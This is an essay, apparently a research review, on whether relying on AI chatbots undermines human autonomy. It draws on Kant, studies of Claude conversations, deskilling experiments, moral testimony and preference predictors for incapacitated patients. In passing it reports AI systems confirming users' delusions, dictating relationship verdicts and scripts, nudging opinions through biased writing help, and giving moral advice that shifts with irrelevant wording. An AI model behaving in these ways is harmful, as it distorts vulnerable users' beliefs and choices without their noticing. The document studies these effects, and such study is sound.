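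Kantians disagree about whether this makes using a chatbot wrong. Aylsworth and Castro argued in 2024 that students who write humanities essays with ChatGPT violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, Sticker (2026) prefers to draw on Kant's ban on treating other people as mere means. In *Using AI, Using Humanity*, Aylsworth and Castro (2026) report his further objection that their argument would absurdly oblige every student to specialise in the humanities. A more modest duty to maintain one's capacity for judgement would avoid this objection, but it wouldn't specify which decisions people should make themselves.

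The Jacobin essay offers little evidence that people are losing their judgement. It cites an MIT study that found reduced brain activity in regular users of chatbots, but people can be expected to work less hard at a task when they hand over part of it. Better evidence would show that people hand over decisions in ways that conflict with their own values, or that they make worse judgements once they no longer have the chatbot.

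### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conflicts with people's values in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

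Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince her that the land is only scrub. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above trees when that isn't her own ranking. Or she might understand the facts and her own values but, short of time, submit a public comment written by the chatbot that misstates her position.

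A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which means features of a conversation that make such distortion possible. One version of Claude first removed conversations in which the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. A user who asks whether to send a message now has mild potential for distorted action, while one who regularly asks what to do about significant decisions has moderate potential. The company that makes Claude, Anthropic, published the rates in this form:

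| Kind of potential | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

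Severe cases are therefore rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The ratings are also less precise than the figures suggest. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

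The rates vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, the rate was below 1 per cent. The overall average is therefore a poor guide for someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about her marriage.

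In those personal conversations, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and Claude sometimes replied with verdicts such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others asked for messages to send to a partner and got complete scripts, some with instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users seldom objected. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude was complying rather than steering them.

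This explanation fits the half of Kant's essay in which he blames the ward, but it also suits the company best. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, and potential for disempowerment was more common in those. Kant blamed laziness and cowardice, but neither fairly describes someone who has just lost her home and can't think clearly.

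### Potential, harm and deference

A conversation with an AI can have high potential for disempowerment without harming anyone. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what she knows about her illness. That control disempowers the patient only if the doctor fails to act in what the patient considers her own interest.

Opus 4.5 searched for signs of actual harm, such as regret, in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. It found signs of distorted belief in about 720 conversations (0.048 per cent of all conversations) and of distorted action in about 270 (0.018 per cent). These are roughly 10 and 2 per cent, respectively, of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for that kind of distortion. It found no signs of distorted value judgements.

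Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and later told Claude "it wasn't me". This is close to the alienation that Christman thinks shows a lack of authenticity. Most users who had adopted a conspiracy theory kept believing it and expressed no regret.

The true numbers could be higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. But counting regret could also overstate the problem, because people also regret messages they wrote entirely by themselves.

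Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference. Children rightly defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either, since a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars may navigate well with GPS. On this view, deference is harmful only if it leads to distorted beliefs, values or actions.

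By that definition, Kant's patient is not disempowered if the physician's diet suits him. The study therefore doesn't directly test the complaint about new guardians, which is that people stop using their own understanding even when things turn out well. Its ratings for values and actions come closer to testing it, because they depend on how much the user hands over to the AI. The rating for reality distortion mostly measures inaccuracy and flattery. A false belief can lead someone to act against her own values, but having one is different from letting someone else decide.

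Deferring to a chatbot about personal matters may not bring better results. In a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve. If that holds generally, Raz's case for deferring is weak in personal matters.

### A rising rate and satisfied users

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used a different sample to look for changes over time. It contained more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

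The researchers could not determine why the rate rose sharply. Anthropic released two new models shortly before the rise, but the rate climbed over several months rather than jumping on the release date. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

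Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they showed signs of having come to believe something false. This resembles the conflict between Ana's clicks and her considered preferences. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

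Companies train chatbots partly on user approval. They build a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will like, and train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so selecting for approval neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse in this test.

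Two of the study's four authors work for Anthropic, and one Anthropic model rated the behaviour of other Anthropic models. The company has an interest in low numbers, although it published the unflattering findings about approval and the rise over time. Sharma and colleagues released their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots, but outsiders can't check the original ratings because they don't have the conversations.

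### What people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various hypothetical tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of each task. Between April and July 2026, each person rated nine tasks from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

The average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where people wanted no AI involvement in 32 per cent of answers. Across all tasks, people wanted to hand over everything in 15 per cent of answers and nothing in 16 per cent.

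Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the AI was the best predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with about half a point more delegation. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference after they accounted for the other factors. People who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. Greater accuracy would not remove this worry, because it concerns the value of doing things oneself.

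Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system does much of the work but the user makes the final decision. One participant wanted the system to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Asking for approval would meet one of the conditions for autonomous delegation, that people can take a decision back.

The evidence that people want the final say is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Of the 2,156 written answers that Wheeler and colleagues could classify, 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself, with some asking for both. Only 9 per cent explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule the result. Others may have taken that right for granted, since they were asked only how they would like the AI to do the task. People who insist on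 approving everything may also stop reading the requests after approving many of them. Officials who review automated decisions face the same risk.

The participants had all used AI before, most of them liked it, and none had to live with the delegation they described. They were cautious about relying on AI for emotional support, but in conversations where users were strongly attached to Claude, the role those users most often gave it was therapist. The two studies involved different people, so this doesn't show anyone acting against their own stated views, but people in distress may well delegate more than they would endorse in a survey.

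"Communication" also covers very different decisions. Someone who has a letter translated still decides what it says, but someone who asks for a script to end a relationship may be relying on AI for what to think as well as how to say it.

### Self-government within a skill

A doctor can lose her autonomy in making diagnoses while keeping it in the rest of her life. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) call this kind of autonomy domain-specific. It requires competence, meaning skilled judgement in a particular field, and authenticity, meaning that her values about that field are her own.

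Skilled people know when to distrust their tools. A radiologist who sees a patient start breathing during an MRI scan will pause, because she knows the image will be inaccurate. AI systems seldom give such warnings, and can report high confidence in a wrong answer. This makes it hard to defer selectively, because overruling a system helps only when it is wrong. A doctor who can't tell when her software is likely to fail will either follow it too often or ignore it too often.

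AI can also influence the values and opinions that people bring to their decisions. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had biased towards one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and to agree with it when asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it didn't.

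In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making its mistakes after the researchers removed it. Neither result shows how long such influence lasts. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can't be authentic unless she could become aware of it, because otherwise she can't ask whether it fits her view of herself. Most of the writers in the earlier experiment hadn't noticed the bias, but they might have recognised its influence if told about it.

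Buijsman and colleagues accept some loss of independence. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may still produce better programs than before, and hardly anyone minds that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic. But calculators are far more reliable than current AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to spot, so people who supervise an unreliable AI system still need the skill it replaces.

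### Do people get worse without AI?

Much of the older evidence on deskilling that Buijsman and colleagues review does not measure skill. Finance professionals reported that they knew less about their customers' data as they relied more on AI, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. One study did find that auditors who had mostly worked with support software were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another, students gave worse feedback on each other's work after researchers took away their AI prompts, but that may show only that the prompts had been useful.

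A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they began to use it. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths during the examination, but still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the change, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4 per cent).

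The doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within months. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. If the software did cause it, the doctors lost part of their competence without deciding to give it up.

Whether people lose skill seems to depend on what the AI does for them. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used a chatbot built on the same model but instructed to give hints instead of answers. They did even better on the practice problems, and about as well on the exam as students who had practised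 without a chatbot.

Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players can study with these programs, but they have to choose their own moves in a tournament. A doctor who has the software running at every examination may never practice deciding without it.

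### Designing for judgement

Buijsman and colleagues' most promising proposal is to give people work of their own rather than only the job of correcting a machine. People find it hard to stay alert when a system rarely fails. The more drivers trust a self-driving car, the longer they take to react. Their reactions did not slow in this way when software only nudged the steering wheel and changed the pedal pressure, leaving them to drive. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist read every image unaided, an AI system examined the images separately, and a flag from either led to further examination. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual two radiologists.

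If people and software have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that the software warn its users. It could alert them when a case differs greatly from its training data, since AI is usually less reliable on unfamiliar cases. It could also flag facts it has not taken into account. For example, NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether patients are addicted to opioids, can count painkillers they bought for a pet, so doctors would benefit from seeing which prescriptions came from a vet. Researchers have yet to test how well such warnings work. The explanations AI systems currently give for their outputs have mostly not helped people make better decisions.

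Warnings also can't help people who aren't free to act on them. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare recommends risk being labelled as overprescribers and losing their licences. A doctor in this position may have kept all her skill but find it too risky to use.

Another proposal is regular practice without AI, modelled on the training that pilots must repeat throughout their careers. This would take time, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents the loss of skill that AI causes. It makes most sense for beginners, because they haven't yet acquired the skill.

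To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest small obstacles that make users stop and reflect, and assistants that adapt to each user's values. Adaptation is riskier because an assistant that takes its user's values as given will put less pressure on them, but may also tell her whatever she wants to hear. For example, when Claude confirmed people's delusions, its responses were already closely adapted to their beliefs.

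### Scoring assistants on their support for agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether assistants behave in ways that should help users to stay in charge. They used one AI model to simulate users' requests and another to grade the assistants' replies on six kinds of behaviour. Their scores, out of 100, include these for one model from October 2024 and two from August 2025:

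| Behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | GPT-5 Thinking (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 66.9 | 62.2 | 81.4 |
| Avoids manipulating values | 14.5 | 34.9 | 56.2 |
| Corrects misinformation | 50.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 58.1 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Encourages learning | 48.3 | 62.0 | 32.8 |
| Maintains social boundaries | 89.2 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
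| Average | 54.6 | 53.4 | 52.7 |

The averages are almost the same, but the models have different strengths. GPT-5 Thinking was the best of the three at correcting false claims and the worst at leaving important decisions to the user. The newer models informed users much better than the older one but were much less likely to keep a social distance from them. Companies have released many models since August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants, but they show that a more capable model doesn't automatically support its users' agency more.

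An average also hides a disagreement about what supporting agency means. Asking clarifying questions helps an assistant act on the user's values, which nearly any theory of autonomy would favour. Maintaining social boundaries is more disputed. Suppose a lonely man knows what a chatbot is and wants one as a companion. An assistant that keeps its distance may protect him from dependence, but it also overrides his considered choice for his own good, as one of Kant's guardians might.

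## Can a person take moral advice from a machine and still act autonomously?

A person can take moral advice from a machine and still act autonomously if she accepts the advice because of the reasons for it, and not just because the machine gave it. This standard is stricter than the one most people apply to other advice. They don't think less of a driver who follows a route planner without knowing anything about the traffic. Moral decisions are different because Kant had them in mind when he called a will heteronomous if its law comes from outside it.

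### Deferring about right and wrong

Suppose a woman deciding whether to give up meat asks a well-informed friend whether pigs can suffer, and believes the answer. Nobody would object. She then asks whether eating meat is wrong. The friend says yes, and the woman gives up meat without asking why. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls this trusting pure moral testimony, or forming a moral judgement only because someone else has made it. Many philosophers find this odd, even if the friend is right and the woman gains knowledge by believing her.

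Two explanations of the oddity don't work. If there were no moral truths, the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgements, not to insist on making one's own. People also disagree so much about ethics that it is hard to tell who is good at it, but that gives the woman as much reason to doubt her own judgement as her friend's.

Hills's explanation is that the woman lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why eating meat is wrong. Hills defines this understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion, and she can do both in similar cases. The woman in the example may not know whether her new rule covers oysters or leather shoes. People acquire these abilities by practice,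 as they learn to ride a bicycle, so her friend can't pass them on just by telling her the answer.

Understanding also affects how much credit people deserve. Kant thought a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of self-interest does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Hills says the same of a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes the action right, such as the customer's claim to her own money. Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, and Markovits thinks someone who acts on moral testimony can likewise do the right thing for the right reason.

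*In defense of moral testimony*, by Hills's main critic, Sliwa (2012), points out that people rely on one another's moral judgement all the time. In one example, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to let the richer set of parents pay more. They may know those parents would happily agree, but not whether it is fair to ask. They don't trust their own judgement because they would benefit from a yes. A doctor might ask a colleague to read a friend's X-ray for a similar reason. Experience matters too, since someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness.

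Sliwa thinks that the cases that make moral testimony look bad are bad for other reasons. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her. This is disturbing because he doesn't know the answer, not because he asks, and since he doesn't know, he should ask.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement should sometimes do as they are told, and says only that this falls short of an ideal. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but that refusing to listen to a reliable adviser doesn't give them understanding either. People who take advice can still seek understanding later, as the woman who gave up meat could by asking her friend for the reasons.

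Sliwa's defence of moral testimony doesn't automatically extend to chatbots. The couple's friend is useful because she has nothing to gain from the wedding and they have reason to trust her judgement. Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, so a chatbot may be more likely than the friend to tell the couple what they hope to hear. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also criticises Hills for neglecting the role of first-hand experience in moral understanding. A chatbot can produce explanations of why bullying is wrong, but it has learned about bullying from other people's accounts.

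### An advisor that calculates and an assistant that asks

Philosophers had designed moral advisers before chatbots became popular. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people often fall short of their own standards. A shopper who cares about hens, for example, doesn't have time to find out which eggs are really free-range. She would tell the artificial moral advisor what she values, and it would gather the facts and recommend the option that fits her values best. If she couldn't state her principles, the software could work them out from her answers to questions, or she could choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts. Built-in "moral filters" would stop it from recommending things like killing or stealing.

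Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their proposed artificial moral advisor would enhance its users' autonomy by helping them live by their own values. Each recommendation has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". This resembles Kant's hypothetical imperatives, but following it needn't make the user heteronomous. A shopper may think that she must avoid cruelty whatever she happens to want, and need the advisor only for facts about farms.

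Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, contrast such systems with what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which a machine makes the moral decisions and people obey. They reject exhaustive enhancement partly because it would fix morality at the views of the machine's programmers, so a nineteenth-century version might have approved of slavery. But they think Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor still leaves its user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the results, without understanding how they follow from those values. If the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before she had it. The advisor also gives her little reason to question her initial values.

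Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that surprising advice makes people think. If the advisor told a utilitarian to give half her income to charity, she might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she wasn't a utilitarian. But advice she found agreeable would not make her think, even if her principles were bad.

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant instead. The user offers her own solution first, and the assistant asks why she believes it, what she means by a word, or whether she realises that two of her claims conflict. It can also correct her facts, describe what moral philosophers have said, warn her that she is too tired to decide well, and suggest how to carry out her decision. It never tells her which decision is right, so she has "the first and the final word".

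One of Sliwa's examples shows how the two designs differ. A journalist is about to leave for a dangerous conflict zone. Her family will be terribly worried if she tells them where she is going, but she fears that avoiding their questions would amount to lying.

Suppose she tells the artificial moral advisor to give honesty a weight of 60 per cent and her family's peace of mind 40 per cent, and it scores her options out of 10 on each. Telling her family everything gets 10 for honesty and 2 for peace of mind, a total of 6.8 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2). Avoiding their questions gets 7 for peace of mind. If avoiding them is hardly dishonest and scores 9 for honesty, its total is 8.2 and the advisor recommends it. If it is almost a lie and scores 3, its total is 4.6 and the advisor recommends telling them everything.

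The recommendation therefore depends on how dishonest it is to avoid the questions, which is what she wanted to know. If the advisor chooses the score, it makes a moral judgement for her while appearing only to apply her principles. If she has to supply the score, she must answer her original question herself. She still chooses the values and can ignore the result, but the advisor may take over the hardest part of the moral thinking. This problem hardly arises with the eggs, because what the shopper lacks is information.

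With the Socratic assistant, the journalist has to make a proposal, such as saying that she is going abroad for work and changing the subject if anyone asks where. The assistant might ask what she counts as a lie, whether she hopes her family will believe something false, and how she would feel if her brother did the same to her. She might decide that she may keep quiet about her destination but mustn't let them think she is in Paris. She could explain this distinction to someone else and use it again before her next trip, so she would have much of what Hills means by understanding. But the assistant leaves all the reasoning to her, and she might reason carefully and still make a bad decision.

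The Socratic assistant isn't neutral either, because somebody has to decide which questions it asks. Lara and Deckers' list includes asking the user whether she knows that her value is uncommon, which could push her from an unusual but sound judgement towards a more conventional one. They also expect people to trust the assistant more than they trust human advisers, and to find its reasoning harder to resist. A person who changes her mind because of a good question is still thinking for herself, but she is deferring to the machine if she changes it because she assumes that it must have seen a mistake.

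Part of Lara and Deckers' case against letting machines make moral decisions is out of date. They imagine that Geoff, who likes mussels, finds some unknown animals that look like them. If the animals spoke to him, he might be moved to spare them, whereas Lara and Deckers thought a computer could only apply criteria its programmers had fixed in advance. Current chatbots can respond sensibly to situations nobody prepared them for. But Lara and Deckers also argue that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity, and a chatbot could handle new cases without having it.

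Their other argument, that people learn to reason by reasoning, has held up better. It fits the experiment in which Turkish students learned less mathematics with a chatbot that gave answers than with one that gave hints. Moral reasoning might work the same way, though it has no answer key. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI would improve people morally more than human teaching does only if it aimed to strengthen their capacity to decide reflectively. One of the researchers Nautilus interviewed said that nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it. Users can now get something similar by telling an ordinary chatbot to reply only with questions.

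### Influence that people underestimate

In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested what happens when a chatbot simply gives its opinion. They first asked ChatGPT about versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, even though the researchers had changed only the wording of the question, not its meaning (The Decoder, *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think*).

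*ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes an experiment on how a chatbot's advice affected the moral judgements of 767 participants. The advice influenced them even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much.

A person can be influenced and still be autonomous, since a good argument ought to change people's minds. Inconsistent advice is more worrying. If ChatGPT's answer about whether to sacrifice someone depends on how a person phrases the question, and her judgement follows the answer, then her judgement depends partly on phrasing that is irrelevant to the moral question. She also can't correct for an influence she doesn't think she is under, so a label saying that the advice comes from a machine is not enough to protect her.

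The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and later models may give steadier answers. Steadier answers would remove the dependence on wording but not the unnoticed influence, and a chatbot that consistently gave mistaken advice would push all its users the same way. The influence could also be weaker or stronger outside the laboratory. Few people have a settled opinion about runaway trolleys, so they may be easier to sway about them than about their own families. But the participants had no particular attachment to ChatGPT, unlike the Claude users who trusted only Claude's ethical guidance.

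*AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), a set of slides about this experiment and two related studies, reports that people tend to take advantage of a bot's failures rather than correct them. Someone who lets a convenient mistake stand hasn't given up her judgement to the machine, as she would by deferring to it, but in Kant's terms she is still heteronomous because she is following her own inclination.

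### Duties to oneself

Some Kantians believe that a person who lets a chatbot do her moral thinking can violate a duty to herself, even if she harms nobody else. They rely on the Formula of Humanity, a version of Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means.

In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) apply this to students. They first reject three easier arguments against using a chatbot. It might be cheating, but a university could change its rules. Students might lose a skill, but few people regret that they can't change a typewriter ribbon. Saying that writing is a way of thinking isn't enough either, because some difficult thinking is pointless. A satisfactory argument has to identify something valuable for its own sake, show that it really is valuable,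 and explain why writing essays serves it.

Aylsworth and Castro appeal to humanity, which they define as the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. They mean personal autonomy, not Kant's moral autonomy. They argue that nobody can consistently deny the value of this capacity, because anyone who argues against it is using the same ability to evaluate ends that she claims not to value. Students develop this capacity when they weigh reasons for and against a conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong.

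The step from using a capacity to valuing it for its own sake is doubtful. A prisoner who digs a tunnel with a spoon relies on it completely, but he doesn't have to value it once he is out. Aylsworth and Castro could reply that people can never stop using their capacity to evaluate ends. That would make the capacity indispensable, but a duty for everyone to improve it needs a further argument.

Lanzing, Nys and Smits, in *Thinking for Yourself*, extend the argument to people who ask AI whom to vote for, which causes to support or what to look for in a partner. They worry less about the results than about the disrespect people show for their own rationality. They draw on Kant's view that people must not degrade themselves or stupefy themselves with drink. However, they accept that sound use of AI may strengthen people's thinking.

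The duty to develop one's capacities is what Kant calls a wide duty, which leaves people a lot of freedom over how and when to fulfil it, so asking a chatbot one question about an election could not breach it. The comparison with drink, which suggests a stricter duty, fits most users poorly, because they can still check a chatbot's answer, whereas a drunk person can't reason properly until he is sober. The objection is strongest against people who have stopped checking.

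Martin Sticker's reply to Aylsworth and Castro, *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, shifts the focus from what users owe themselves to the ban on treating other people merely as means. Using someone as a means is not wrong in itself. A customer uses a baker to get bread, but the baker has agreed to the exchange and has purposes of her own. Sticker thinks being a means for others can even be valuable, but he argues that AI may endanger this by reducing some workers to mere means and by making it harder for workers to function as ends on their own terms.

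Sticker's objection is firmer in one respect, because many people who doubt that they can wrong themselves accept that they can wrong a worker. But it doesn't replace the complaint about heteronomy, because a company could treat every worker well and still sell a chatbot that makes all its users' moral decisions. Sticker also thinks that Aylsworth and Castro use the word "humanity" ambiguously. Aylsworth and Castro defend their original argument in a reply from September 2026.

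### Moral settings in a self-driving car

A company can also build a moral decision into a product, so that its user never faces the question. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar imagines someone travelling alone in a self-driving car towards a narrow tunnel. A child falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

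Millar thinks that when a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passenger or a child, the choice is an end-of-life decision for the passenger and has no single correct answer. Doctors don't impose their own answers to such questions on patients, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation. By the same reasoning, a designer who fixes how every car responds is paternalistic. An elderly passenger might always want to sacrifice herself for a child, while other people might not. Millar suggests that designers consult users only when a decision is serious enough, as doctors do with consent.

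Millar compares choosing a car's ethics setting to refusing chemotherapy, but the patient risks only her own life, whereas the car's setting also decides whether a child lives. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. The child has not agreed to die for the passenger, so Bracanović argues that such a setting treats the child merely as a means. Millar's analogy works better for a device like an implanted defibrillator, whose shocks a dying patient may want to switch off.

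Bracanović describes an argument by Gogoll and Müller that personal settings could also leave everyone worse off. Suppose that 100 crashes a year force a choice between one passenger and two pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, 200 people die, but if every car saves the greater number, only 100 do. A person equally likely to be in any of the three positions would be half as likely to die under the second rule. Yet whatever other people choose, she can reduce her own risk further by setting her car to protect her. If everyone does this, 200 people die. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose one setting that minimises harm.

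A German government ethics commission objected that people under a mandatory setting would "no longer be autonomous but heteronomous" in life-or-death situations. The objection is too hasty, because people could reasonably endorse a traffic rule that halved everyone's risk. Bracanović also opposes mandatory settings, partly because they sacrifice some people to save others, and he would give cars no rules for choosing between lives. But a car without such rules still has to do something, and if its designers make it brake in a straight line, it will hit the child in front of the tunnel.

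Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair think the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save (see Hölzer's 2025 review of their book in *Enter Technico*). The chapter *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes a compromise in which the law would require default settings but users would keep some choice. One option is to divide the decisions by who bears the risk. The law could limit the danger that any car imposes on other people and let passengers accept more danger themselves. The elderly woman who would rather hit the wall than the child could then set her car to do so when she is travelling alone. A designer who prevented this would overrule her conscience without protecting anyone else.

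## Can a prediction of what someone would choose stand in for their choice?

A correct prediction can get someone the result she would have chosen, but she still hasn't chosen it. This matters more when somebody could simply ask her than when she can no longer choose. Unlike the elderly passenger who sets her car to spare a child, most patients who lose the ability to decide about their treatment have not decided in advance what should happen.

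### The patient nobody can ask

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a married woman of 26, called S. Her heart stops one morning, and the lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her doctors ask her family whether to continue it or let her die. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

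Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when an important decision arises, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A relative usually decides instead. In many countries, the relative is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made if she were able, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to decide the same way. Better prediction can help only with the factual question.

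Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. In a systematic review cited by Funer and Hempeler, they were wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases, while random guessing would be wrong on half of all yes-or-no questions. Earp and colleagues add that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, which is when the patient's view matters most. Relatives' own values may interfere with their predictions. In a study reported in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), relatives' assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

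### From a survey to a "digital psychological twin"

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask a large number of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record facts such as their age, religion and education. A program would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want. Doctors and relatives could use the estimate only as an aid to discussion, or doctors could treat it as a default. They would follow a weak default unless a relative objected. They would follow a strong default unless they had compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values, so a daughter who disagreed with the program would have to make a case against it.

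Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version. They would fine-tune a large language model on the patient's emails, blog posts and medical records. While she was well, she could also answer questions about possible treatments or choose between options in a series of trade-offs. Her relatives' answers could supply missing information. The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could consult about her treatment. Its main attraction is for patients with unusual preferences. Most women of S's age might refuse tube feeding, but S's own writing might suggest that she would want it.

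### How accurate are the prototypes?

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working prototype based on machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

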